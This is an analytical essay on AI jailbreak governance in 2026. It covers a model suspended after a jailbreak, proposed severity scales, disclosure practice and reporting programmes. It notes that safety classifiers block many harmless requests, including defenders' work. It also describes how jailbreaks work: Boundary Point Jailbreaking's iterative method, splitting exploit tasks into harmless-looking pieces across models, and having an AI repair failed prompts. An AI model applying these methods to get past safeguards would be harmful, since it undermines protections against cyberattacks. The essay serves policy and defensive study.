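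OpenAI replies in a footnote to its framework that for new kinds of severe risk, developers may need safeguards against "harms that have never been realized". Companies can learn from ordinary cyberattacks because there are many of them and most do limited damage. If developers waited for similar evidence in biology, it might come from an epidemic. The laboratory barrier may also weaken quickly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a recent OpenAI test that measured how much of a simulated laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms.

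The reply is convincing on when to set a threshold, but it doesn't settle where the threshold should be or how strict the safeguards should be. Strict safeguards also block students, doctors and researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the model block about 85% fewer biology requests in August to reduce false alarms. It kept the restrictions on fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or a weapon. Anthropic could loosen overly strict safeguards within months. A developer whose safeguards are too loose can tighten them later, but it can't take back what users have already learned.

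## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and the scoring of jailbreaks

In June 2026 the US government decided that the hacking safeguards on a new Anthropic model were inadequate, and the model went offline three days after its release. The immediate cause was a jailbreak. Officials and the company disagreed about how dangerous it was and had no shared way to measure the danger. Anthropic has since proposed a scale that rates the severity of jailbreaks partly by how much skill an attacker needs.

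### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore gave Mythos 5 only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. It offered Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. At launch, Anthropic described these safeguards as extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

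Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that Amazon called administration officials about this on Thursday evening, and that at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details.

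At about 5:30 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter placing both models under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals, including many of Anthropic's own staff, from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

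The government let Mythos 5 return to some American organisations on 26 June. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and it objected to Anthropic's response as well as to the jailbreak. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had dismissed the problem as isolated. This person said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

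Anthropic argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its own tests, several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty program, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask, and that the model was supposed to answer them.

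Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in the report weren't dangerous. But officials also had to consider what else the method might produce, since a prompt that gets a harmless answer from a very capable model might get a harmful one if changed. Anthropic said the method revealed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but that was its own conclusion, and Moussouris got the report from Anthropic.

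Critics have a stronger case that Anthropic should have paused access than that it should have fixed the problem. Less than a day passed between Amazon's call and the export order, which was enough time to switch the model off but hardly enough to reproduce the jailbreak and train a classifier to block it. Anthropic did that work during the suspension.

Anthropic also disputed a separate jailbreak that a researcher announced just after the launch. The company told SecurityWeek that some of the published outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

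### The safety margin and who pays for it

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests than before, particularly in routine coding and debugging.

These mistakes are partly deliberate. In a post published with the model's return, Anthropic divides hacking-related requests into four categories:

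- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply;
- high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, writing exploits and testing the security of industrial controllers;
- low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find;
- benign uses, such as debugging and fixing known flaws.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block everything in the first two categories. They can't place every request correctly, so Anthropic also sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A jailbreak that makes requests look slightly safer than they are may get some requests in the margin past the classifiers without getting any dangerous ones through. Anthropic says this is what Amazon's researchers did.

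The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, estimated that the model's safeguards, including those for biology and AI research, interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests. If one request in 10,000 were malicious, a 5% block rate would stop about 500 of those requests, and at least 499 of them would be harmless. Even so, thezvi thought the trade-off was worthwhile, because users who disliked it could keep using Opus 4.8, and without strict safeguards all users would have had to use Opus for everything.

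That argument holds better for ordinary users than for security professionals, whose work falls largely into the blocked categories. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks and being switched to Opus 4.8. Moussouris said that all AI models need to help defenders in the way Amazon's researchers had tested, or defence won't keep up with attackers. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same things, its new classifier keeps very little from attackers while hindering legitimate users.

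Anthropic has since relaxed part of the policy. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, states that anyone may use the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. If the flaws in Amazon's report were in source code, users can now get much of what the researchers needed a jailbreak for. Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Anthropic's Opus 5.

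### Four axes of severity

A government can't sensibly suspend a model whenever somebody jailbreaks it, because somebody nearly always will. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. CNAS attributes the recent ease of finding jailbreaks to Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a method the institute developed in February. Normally, an attacker whose prompt is blocked doesn't learn how close it came to succeeding. The new method adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through. It then tests changes to a piece of attack text and keeps those that let more prompts through, gradually removing the distortions until the attack text works on the original prompts.

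Anthropic's proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is meant to separate serious jailbreaks from the rest. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
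| Breadth | The jailbreak works on a single flaw | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Using it takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The scale separates three kinds of skill. Discoverability covers the skill needed to find a jailbreak, ease of weaponization covers the skill needed to use one that somebody else has found, and capability gain covers the hacking skill that the model supplies. In this respect the scale is closer to ENISA's smartcard scheme, which scores identifying and exploiting an attack separately, than to CVSS, which leaves out the attacker's skill.

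If capability gain is zero, evaluators stop and assign CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which they can raise if, for example, the jailbreak uncovers a serious unknown flaw in widely used software or the developer can't fix it soon. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives two of Anthropic's examples: CJS-4 for a public prompt that switches off safeguards for many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 for help with a database attack found in common tutorials.

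By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak provided no capability gain, so it would also rate CJS-0. The scale wouldn't have settled the June dispute, because an official who doubted that account could have given a higher score. But it would have focused the argument on whether other models could do the same, which both sides could test.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the scale but point out that developers now grade jailbreaks of their own models and have reason to understate them. They propose that an independent body do the grading. Resilient Cyber has similar doubts and would prefer an organisation such as OWASP to run the scale. The article discloses that its author helped found OWASP's own scoring project for AI flaws.

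### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a free logging component that very many Java programs used. When the flaw became public in December 2021, attackers could take over many servers by getting them to record a single line of text. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding this flaw at different times.

Suppose the jailbreak leads the model to find Log4Shell and nothing else. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would score high for capability gain but zero for breadth. Evaluators could use their discretion to raise the level if the total looked too low for a flaw that endangered servers around the world. Today the jailbreak would rate CJS-0 for the same output, because every scanner detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

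The lower score makes sense for Log4Shell partly because the owners of most systems have had years to fix the flaw, but the scale doesn't measure that. The score falls only because attackers have gained other ways to find the flaw since 2021. If a competitor released a model next week that could find unknown flaws as well as Fable 5 can, a serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could drop to CJS-0 before anybody had fixed any of those flaws.

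Each release can therefore lower the scores of jailbreaks found in the next, so evaluators may rate every jailbreak as minor while attackers' abilities grow substantially. Poorly defended competitors, such as the two cheaply jailbroken models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, make this problem worse, because the least careful developers will set the baseline for everyone if evaluators treat whatever those models can do as already available. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids the same problem in biology.

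A moving baseline is still right for deciding how to respond to a particular jailbreak. Blocking Fable 5 from finding a flaw achieves little if attackers can find it with five other models, and the block takes a useful tool away from defenders. But a developer or government deciding whether to release a more powerful model needs to know how much attackers' abilities have grown in total, which requires a fixed baseline. Evaluators could score each jailbreak against both.

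Even the moving baseline can be hard to establish. Before the release of Fable 5.1, the testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get it to reproduce exploits for known flaws. The testers never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions they got one by dividing the task into harmless-looking requests and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. In one of these sessions, against Log4Shell, Fable wrote several components in separate conversations and the weaker model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help. If so, these attacks would rate CJS-0, but that is a prediction, whereas in June the company had tested weaker models on the task.

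### How many people can use a jailbreak

CNAS published its own four axes for scoring jailbreaks on 26 June, four days before Anthropic first outlined the scale. Two closely resemble Anthropic's. "Unlocks" measures how dangerous the resulting material is and whether people could already get it. "Universality" measures how many requests the jailbreak works on. Unlike Anthropic's "breadth" axis, it covers other subjects as well as hacking.

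The third axis, "depth", separates jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that work in a long conversation or throughout an agent's task. Anthropic has no equivalent axis, although the difference matters for hacking, where agents can complete attacks that novices with chatbots usually can't. The UK institute extended its Fable 5 jailbreak from single exchanges to agent tasks within days.

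The fourth is "diffusion", or how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It is lowest when only one sophisticated team can, higher when less capable groups share methods, higher again when somebody publishes the technique, and highest when somebody publishes a finished prompt. The last step resembles the move from the papers on cookie theft to Firesheep, because anyone can paste a prompt without having to work out how to apply the technique. Anthropic's scale can also register that step, but under ease of weaponization, because a public technique already gets the top score for discoverability.

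Neither scheme estimates how many people would use a jailbreak, and this matters most for jailbreaks that help novices a little. Anthropic's capability gain axis measures whether a jailbreak helps experts "and not only novices". In a hypothetical case where all the prompts are public and easy to use, a jailbreak that gives a novice expert-level work can still get the top score, but one that gives beginners only modest help scores low, however many beginners there are.

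| | Users | Extra break-ins per user | Damage per break-in | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatly helps experts | 200 | 20 | $500,000 | $2 billion |
| Modestly helps novices | 20,000 | 1 | $20,000 | $400 million |
| Modestly helps more novices | 200,000 | 1 | $20,000 | $4 billion |

Giving more weight to experts puts the first two rows in the right order. The third jailbreak does ten times as much damage as the second and twice as much as the first, but it gets the same score as the second. Its prompt was already public and easy to use, so its scores for availability and ease of use can't rise any further. Evaluators could choose to raise the level, but only if they had already estimated the number of users.

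The best defence of Anthropic's weighting is that novices can already get modest help elsewhere. If another model would help the same 200,000 people equally well, the jailbreak adds little and should score low. Help with finding flaws that nobody else can find is much harder to replace. The defence fails when the jailbroken model offers novices something they can't easily get from another model, such as an agent that recovers from its own mistakes.

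Anthropic gives novices more weight in its other work. Its lower threshold for biology concerns people with basic training, and its study of 832 banned accounts found that technical skill no longer separated high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. Anthropic says the difference was orchestration, meaning how attackers organised the AI's work. The hacking classifiers also exclude fraud and social engineering that doesn't involve malicious software, although giving many people a little help may do the most damage there. Anthropic says it handles some of these subjects with separate classifiers.

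### The scale since July

Anthropic published the scale in July as an early draft. In its September documentation for Fable 5.1, it used the same four axes and reported no evidence of a critical jailbreak for that model, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped draft the scale, but none appears to have adopted it publicly. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called on other developers to join the work and extend it to biology and other dangerous subjects. Anthropic now accepts outside reports of possible hacking jailbreaks, which should give it more cases to test the scale on.

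CNAS wants the government to run a permanent process in which CAISI and the NSA reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and assess their severity. The response could range from fixing the jailbreak to checking users' identities or, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. Anthropic has promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks. But an official told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. That rule depends on what a model can do, so a low jailbreak score wouldn't exempt a model that capable.

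The history of CVSS is a reason not to decide such cases by severity score alone. For years, federal agencies used CVSS scores to set deadlines for fixing software flaws. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA has replaced this with a method that also considers circumstances, because the score didn't reflect whether attackers were using the flaw or whether the affected system was exposed. Scores for jailbreaks have the same problem, since the same jailbreak is far more dangerous on an agent that controls a company's main systems than on a customer-service chatbot.

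## Publishing a method that anyone can copy

Someone who discovers a serious jailbreak has to decide whom to tell. The developer needs the details to fix it, but anyone else who gets the prompt can use it just by pasting it in. People who find flaws in ordinary software have long faced a similar choice, and many now practice coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing after an agreed time, usually about 90 days.

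The practice grew out of a long dispute between researchers and software companies. Companies often preferred researchers to keep quiet, while supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish everything immediately. In August 2003, Darren Bennett argued on the Full Disclosure mailing list that a locksmith who publishes how to break into a badly made lock helps everybody, because customers can't choose well without all the information. Quiet warnings can also achieve little, as when websites ignored cookie theft until Firesheep came out. But full disclosure gives attackers the details before anyone has a fix.

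According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, CERT/CC, the American coordination centre, has offered a compromise since 1988. It accepts reports of flaws, coordinates repairs among all the affected companies and publishes an advisory once they have a fix. This gives companies time to fix a flaw but stops them from hiding it forever. Anthropic notes that security specialists have long believed this helps defenders more than attackers, and that the US government considers responsible disclosure "clearly in the national interest" in the vast majority of cases.

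That belief is justified only if someone can fix the flaw, the fix reaches users within months, and few people can use the flaw in the meantime. These conditions often hold for software, but they failed in two well-documented cases involving locks and cars.

### Locks that nobody could patch

In a master-keyed building, each door has its own key and a master key opens them all. Many offices, schools and blocks of flats use such locks. In late 2002 Matt Blaze, a computer scientist at AT&T Labs, finished a study that applied codebreaking methods to these locks. Blaze (2003), in *Master-Keyed Lock Vulnerability*, warned building managers that anyone with access to a single lock and its key could make the master key. Doing so took little skill and left no evidence.

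Blaze first told the lock industry, the police and security specialists about the method privately. He went public in January 2003, after seeing signs that the details were already circulating among criminals, and The New York Times put the story on the front page of its business section. Locksmiths sent him angry letters. Blaze (2003), in *Keep it secret, stupid!*, recalled that most of them called him a moron because everyone already knew about the method, and irresponsible because it was too dangerous to publish, while a few also said it couldn't work.

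The first two of these complaints can both be true if "everyone" means locksmiths, although Blaze thought the complaints cancelled each other out. Robert Darlington, a former locksmith, wrote that the techniques were over a hundred years old and familiar to anyone who had taken the trade association's course. In *Re: Master Key Copying Revealed*, Darlington (2003) also remembered working out the master key of a Las Vegas hotel with colleagues during a locksmiths' convention. The trade relied on trained people to behave well, much as Schneier says professions do.

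However, the method was already known. Colleagues told Blaze that his paper reminded them of their college days, and people found internet posts up to 15 years old that described how to make master keys. Customers knew the least about the weakness. Blaze had heard that the industry had known about it for more than half a century without warning them. Lock designs that resist the method existed, but few people bought them, and Blaze blamed this on buyers' ignorance of the risk.

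A 90-day embargo would have made little difference, because owners had no fix to wait for except new locks. Blaze suggested giving up master keys, storing ordinary keys in a locked cabinet, or dividing a building into several systems so that each master key opened fewer doors. When the only real fix is replacement, every year of secrecy adds more weak locks that owners will eventually have to replace. Publication helps future buyers but exposes people who can't afford to replace their locks soon.

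Neither Blaze nor his critics offered figures on break-ins, so it is hard to say whether publication did more good than harm. The need for a key probably limited the harm. A tenant or student could use the method, but a stranger would first have needed a key to the building.

### The Kia and Hyundai thefts

There is much better data on a later case, in which the attackers themselves published the method. An immobilizer stops a car's engine from starting unless it detects an electronic code from the owner's key. For the 2015 model year, immobilizers were standard on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia model lines sold in the United States, compared with 96% of other manufacturers'. In 2021, teenagers in Milwaukee began filming themselves stealing Kias and Hyundais that lacked immobilizers, using a method that required no technical skill. *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*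 (Rollins, 2024) reports that thefts of the two brands in the city rose by more than 2,500%.

The videos became popular across the country in June 2022. Rollins compared thefts of Kias and Hyundais with thefts of other cars in 60 cities, leaving out Milwaukee and two others where the method seemed to have spread earlier. Over the next 15 months, thefts of the two brands rose by more than 600% relative to other cars, or about 64,000 additional thefts. Thefts of other cars didn't fall, so experienced thieves weren't simply switching brands. Cities with more Facebook friendships linking them to Milwaukee had 55% more Kia and Hyundai thefts than less connected cities. These results are good evidence that the videos created new thieves, though partly by making theft a way to get attention. Rollins couldn't separate the effect of that attention from the effect of the instructions, and a dry technical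 article might have led to fewer thefts.

The insurance figures show the same rise. The table gives theft claims per 1,000 Hyundais and Kias insured for a year, for model years 2003 to 2023. The figures come from two linked American insurance research bodies, in IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) and the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025).

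| Period | Theft claims |
|---|---|
| First half of 2020 | About 1 |
| First half of 2023 | 11.5 |
| Second half of 2023 | 11.7 |
| Second half of 2024 | About 5 |

Other brands had fewer than 1.5 claims per 1,000 in the second half of 2023. All these figures include thefts of parts and belongings as well as whole cars.

Many of the new thieves were too young to drive legally, and some of them died or killed other people in crashes. In February 2023, *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, linked the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. That was probably too low, because Safety Research & Strategies, a firm that had petitioned the regulator for stricter rules, found 21 deaths in news reports up to then. By October 2023 its count had reached 132 crashes and 44 deaths, according to *The Hyundai Kia Theft Mayhem Continues*.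 The firm thinks it missed some, but it counted every fatal crash it found involving a stolen Hyundai or Kia, including some that might have happened without the videos.

### What the software update achieved

Hyundai and Kia announced a free software update for about 8.3 million cars in February 2023, eight months after the videos spread nationally. An updated car should start only with the key in the ignition, but this protection switches on only if the driver locks the doors with the remote control, which many people forget to do.

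The Highway Loss Data Institute compared updated cars with eligible cars that hadn't received the update, allowing for differences such as the model, the state and the driver's age. Updated cars had 46% fewer theft claims and 52% fewer claims for theft of the whole car. They also had 50% more vandalism claims, probably because thieves broke in before discovering that they couldn't start the engine. Someone copying a method from a video may not know that it no longer works, and can still do damage by trying it.

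The update explains only part of the later fall in thefts. By December 2024, about 40% of eligible cars had received it. If it prevented 46% of theft claims on those cars and affected no others, total claims for eligible cars would have fallen by about 18%. They fell by about 70% from their peak in mid-2023. The 40% may be too low, because the list of eligible cars includes some that owners had since scrapped, but even the carmakers' estimate of 60% would give a fall of only 28%. The institute suggests that the update and the publicity around it discouraged thieves from trying cars that didn't have it, and that thieves were targeting the brands less often. This loss of interest seems to have helped here, but waiting for thieves to lose interest is a poor plan for future cases.

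In December 2025, 35 attorneys general reached a settlement with Hyundai and Kia. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025), the states alleged that thieves could, and often did, bypass the companies' software update. Hyundai and Kia agreed to offer a free metal part that protects the ignition, including to owners who already had the update, at a cost that could exceed $500 million. Owners would have a year from receiving a notice in early 2026 to get it fitted. Some cars will therefore get a physical fix more than five years after the first Milwaukee thefts. Thefts of the two brands remained high in 2025 but were still falling, according to F&I and Showroom's *Fewer Cars Disappeared Last Year* (2026).

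Coordinated disclosure couldn't have helped in the usual way, because the teenagers wanted cars and attention and had no reason to warn the manufacturers. Hyundai and Kia still had more notice than software companies usually get. Thefts in Milwaukee soared about a year before the videos spread nationally, and in 2021 the institute published figures on how few of the companies' cars had immobilizers. But the companies had no deadline and no quick way to repair millions of cars they had already sold.

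### Where to report a jailbreak

A company that runs a model on its own servers can block a jailbreak without sending letters to millions of owners, but it is often hard to get the company to accept a report. Longpre and Appel asked developers to improve this in March 2025 in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, which introduced a paper by 34 specialists who wanted legal protection for outside researchers and a shared reporting system.

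Seventeen months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described a system that still barely worked. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excluded jailbreaks from any programmes they had for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

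Google's stated reason is that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers users to report problems inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could either give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a legal form that promised no action. Neither option let them describe a method that worked across many requests.

Developers can often block a particular jailbreak method much sooner than they can fix a model's general weakness to jailbreaks, which, as Google rightly says, takes more than correcting one line of code. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to techniques that use a few examples to stop a whole class of jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained a classifier against the Amazon jailbreak in less than three weeks. Developers need to see a method to block it this way, so the difficulty of a complete fix is a weak reason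 to refuse reports.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. Participants must be accepted into the companies' programmes and sign non-disclosure agreements. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to reveal even jailbreaks it has already fixed. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, finding and message. Participants can't be sure that they may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Both companies also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that participants can't see.

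Someone who refuses to sign has no safe way to report such a jailbreak, and may have broken the developer's terms of use by looking for it. Developers may also have a legal reason to stay silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a danger could help people who later sue the company.

Both writers have a stake in this. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself. But anyone can check their main complaints against the programmes' published rules.

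Anthropic's programme for reporting hacking jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open than its biology programme. Anyone may report a jailbreak through the security company HackerOne without signing a non-disclosure agreement, though the programme doesn't pay. Researchers may tell other affected developers, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic opened the programme shortly after the government forced Fable 5 offline, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains its greater openness.

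A better reason for treating biology differently is that instructions for a biological weapon stay dangerous after the developer has blocked the prompt, whereas owners can patch a software flaw that a jailbroken model reveals. This justifies keeping the model's answers secret, but not forbidding a researcher to say, a year later, that the developer took four months to fix a jailbreak.

On 1 July 2026 researchers released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends one report of a flaw to everyone who needs it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that people often report a flaw to one company when it affects several. The tool can send reports to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. According to the university, specialists there review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can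 also give the flaw a number in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. But at launch only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports, and CERT/CC can't make a developer respond.

### Secrecy and rediscovery

The best argument for secrecy is that people can use a working jailbreak prompt without learning anything first. Older reports of software flaws usually left some work for an expert, which gave defenders time even after publication. A jailbreak prompt is more like the car videos, because people who could never have discovered the method can copy it the same day. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak on social media before developers have a fix. They cite reports that Boko Haram, a jihadist group based in Nigeria, is training members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and attacks. A group like that would benefit from a finished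 prompt.

The main argument against secrecy is that one person's silence doesn't stop others from finding the same thing. Generations of locksmiths, students and burglars found Blaze's method, and FAR.AI's program found dozens of universal jailbreaks by combining public techniques at random. If there were a 10% chance each month that some malicious person independently found a particular jailbreak, the chance that somebody had found it would be about 27% after three months and 92% after two years. A short embargo therefore usually protects people while the developer works on a fix, but an indefinite one mostly hides the problem from customers, as it did with the locks.

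If every tester has signed a non-disclosure agreement, customers and governments have to judge a model's risk from what the developer chooses to publish. Strict agreements can also drive researchers away. Some publish on X instead, and Anthropic has warned that a lack of well-paid official channels could tempt a malicious researcher to sell a jailbreak on the black market.

Most of this information doesn't include the prompts, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the independent body that grades jailbreaks to act as a clearinghouse too. It would receive reports, warn all affected developers at the same time and later publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. A hospital choosing between two models could use those figures without seeing the prompts. The clearinghouse would be an attractive target for thieves, since it would hold working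 jailbreaks for many models.

### More flaws than people can fix

AI is also putting pressure on coordinated disclosure for ordinary software, where the practice had been working reasonably well. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws* reports that the model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Anthropic and six security firms checked 1,752 of these serious flaws and confirmed more than 90%. By May 2026, the projects' maintainers had fixed only 97, according to The Next Web.

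The Next Web reported 1,094 confirmed high or critical flaws at the time, and said flaws were being found orders of magnitude faster than they were being fixed. Part of the gap existed because the project was only a couple of months old and maintainers need time to respond. But Anthropic acknowledged that flaws were proving much harder to fix than to find.

Maintainers can narrow the gap by dealing with the worst flaws first and using AI to write patches, but outsiders can't easily track their progress. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by AI. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck found that the published data covered only a small fraction of the findings and contained many discrepancies, although it called such models incredibly valuable for discovering flaws. Large companies are coping better than volunteers. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks'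 latest release had over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before.

Maintainers also have to sort real flaws from invented ones. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) describes how AI-written reports of worthless findings are overwhelming open-source projects. In July, participants in a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) said that growing numbers of reports were adding work at every stage, from checking a flaw to fixing it. They added that more known flaws don't necessarily mean more risk, and that maintainers should consider whether attackers can reach and exploit each one.

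The usual 90-day disclosure deadline becomes hard to defend in these conditions. In an earlier review of the ledger, VulnCheck noted that 168 findings were about to reach Anthropic's deadline. A company that publishes on time reveals flaws that volunteers haven't been able to repair. If it keeps extending the deadline, maintainers learn that they can ignore it, and other people with similar models may find the same flaws in the meantime.

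Publishing a fix carries a risk too. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public report or from the patch itself. That used to take an expert, but RAND found that an AI agent can write and run code to exploit flaws that are already public. The time between a patch and a usable attack is therefore shrinking, and owners have to install patches faster. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), by OpenSSF, an industry group for open-source security, argues that coordinated disclosure still works and that AI mainly changes the speed of attacks, reports and fixes. Coordinated disclosure does still work for projects that can keep up, but because it is built around a deadline, the change in speed is enough to make it fail for the others.

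### What to publish, when and to whom

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let non-disclosure agreements cover full prompts and harmful answers, but allow researchers to describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable period has passed. They would also let researchers inform governments and other affected developers immediately. A similar division between what stays confidential and what researchers can share makes sense for locks, cars and software.

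| Detail | Who needs it at once | When to make it public |
|---|---|---|
| That a serious flaw exists, and which products it affects | Everyone able to fix it, and governments if lives are at risk | When users can protect themselves, or at a fixed deadline |
| How users can protect themselves | Users | Immediately, if the advice doesn't reveal the method |
| How the method works in general | Everyone able to fix it | After most users have the fix |
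| A finished prompt, program or set of instructions | The few people who must reproduce the flaw | Only once it no longer works on systems in wide use |
| Dangerous answers, such as instructions for a weapon | The developer and vetted specialists | Never |

These embargoes should be shorter if attackers already have the method. Blaze published when he believed that criminals knew the method and building managers didn't, so silence was mainly protecting the criminals. An embargo should also be much shorter for a model that a company can fix overnight than for a car. If no fix is coming, as with copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, waiting for one would mean permanent secrecy. Researchers can still publish how weak the model's safeguards are, so that other people can prepare for what it can do.

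Publishing a general description of an attack is less safe than it used to be. In Yu and colleagues' study of GPT-3.5, an AI eventually got nearly all of the participants' failed jailbreak prompts to work. A reader who can't turn a description into a working prompt may now be able to have a model do it. Before publishing, a researcher could check whether a widely available model can rebuild the attack from the draft. If it can, the draft contains too much detail.

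Researchers can also prove that they know about a flaw without describing it. According to SecurityPal (2026), a company that handles security questionnaires for software firms, Anthropic does this for flaws it hasn't yet disclosed. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the full report. Nobody can practically reconstruct the report from the string, but once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company had written it by the time it published the fingerprint. Outsiders can then see how long the flaw went unfixed, and a maintainer or developer who did nothing for a year can't claim to have just learned about it.

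## Estimating risk when almost anyone can try

Once anyone can copy a method, an analyst needs to know how many people will use it and how often it will work. A score for attackers' skill answers neither question. A more direct estimate multiplies four quantities:

expected successful attacks = people able to try × share who want to × attempts per person × success rate per attempt

Multiplying the expected number of successful attacks by the average harm per success gives the expected harm. If an attack takes a lot of skill, few people can try it, but they tend to succeed more often. A single score for skill mixes these opposite effects, as the dispute over OWASP's scale showed.

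### Few experts or many novices

In this invented example, a small group of experts attacks large companies over a year, while a much larger group of novices uses AI agents to attack small firms.

| | Experts | Novices | Novices compared with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to try | 500 | 5,000,000 | × 10,000 |
| Share who want to | 2% | 0.1% | ÷ 20 |
| Attempts per person | 5 | 20 | × 4 |
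| Success rate per attempt | 40% | 0.5% | ÷ 80 |
| Successful attacks | 20 | 500 | × 25 |
| Harm per success | $10 million | $20,000 | ÷ 500 |
| Total harm | $200 million | $10 million | ÷ 20 |

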